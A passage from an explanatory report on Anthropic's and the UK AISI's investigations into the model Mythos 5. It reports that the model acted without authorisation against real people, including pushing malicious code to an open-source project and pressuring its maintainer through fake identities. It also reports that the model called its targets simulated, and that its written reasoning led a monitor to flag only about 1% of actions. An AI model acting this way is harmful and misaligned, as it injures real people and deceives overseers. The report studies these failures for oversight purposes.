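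In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had done only a preliminary analysis. It changed its mind because later work showed that Mythos 5 recognised the evidence as real when it saw it out of context, gave inconsistent answers under questioning, and kept acting after writing that the target might be real. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It does not claim that Claude secretly knew the truth, and it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of reasoning dishonestly.

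Despite this mistake, Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Resampling and interpretability results depend more on implementation details and leave more room for interpretation. This ranking reflects how well investigators understand each method's errors, and it does not mean that a model's account of itself is usually true. A false sentence in a transcript can still be useful evidence if an investigator compares it with the tool outputs, other answers and the model's actions. A decoded phrase such as "pivots back to rationalizing" is harder to use, because the investigator must first decide whether the decoder invented it.

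A model's written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model's written claims that the environment was simulated led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When the investigators removed the chain of thought and left only the user messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

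Anthropic's revised judgement relies little on the white-box results, which come from the model's activations. Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own and says they "weakly" suggest a mismatch between Mythos 5's statements and its internal state. Without them, the evidence for biased reasoning would still include the out-of-context test, the contradictory answers and the resampling. Some of that evidence comes from experiments on the same model outside the original run, so it is more direct evidence of how Mythos 5 tends to reason than of what happened at any single action.

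### The UK AI Security Institute incident

A separate incident allowed a second team to study the same model. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, described in its *Incident Report* a security exercise it had run 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, a model acted without authorisation against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so this time a false statement about being offline could not explain the model's mistake. AISI said at the time that the evidence about what the model had understood was mixed.

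AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine Mythos 5 runs, out of 43, that included unauthorised actions. Its resampling again showed that timing mattered. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that, from a point before the attack on the project, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of continuations, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the figure for Mythos 5 fell to 13% when the investigators edited its notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of continuations, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers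 raised this only to 5%.

The September experiments fit this pattern. The line that stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route came just before it committed to the plan. In the AISI incident, a warning before the attack also worked well, but evidence presented during the attack had almost no effect. Anyone who asks whether a model uses a condition therefore has to specify the point in the run, because tests could show that the model uses it at the start but not fifty actions later.

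AISI used simulated copies of its original exercise, as well as questions about what was in scope. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often described the people it targeted as simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, although the problems were particularly pronounced in Mythos 5.

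These findings agree with Anthropic's on the main point, that the model's statements about its targets do not reliably govern its actions. They also raise a difficulty with replications, because a model that calls its target simulated is correct when the target is a simulated copy. When Anthropic built its own version of the earlier incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. Mythos 5 gave the same kind of excuse when the people were real, so the excuse alone can't show that a model would behave well outside a test.

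XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Both explanations predict fewer attacks in simulations, so behaviour in simulations alone cannot easily settle the disagreement.

### Anthropic as investigator of its own models

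Anthropic trained these models, chose the methods and reported the results. It has an interest in some of the conclusions, such as that the incidents did not involve a new kind of misalignment and that its newer models behave better. However, its September assessment replaced an earlier account with a less favourable one, and in it Anthropic admits that leaving certain alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training was probably a mistake. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript. Outsiders can use it to reconsider how the model interpreted its evidence, but they would need access to the weights to repeat the work on activations.

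AISI's analysis provides an independent comparison, but only for its own incident, which took place in an exercise AISI had designed. For the earlier incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic says METR will have wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic's description of this access does not mention the models' activations.
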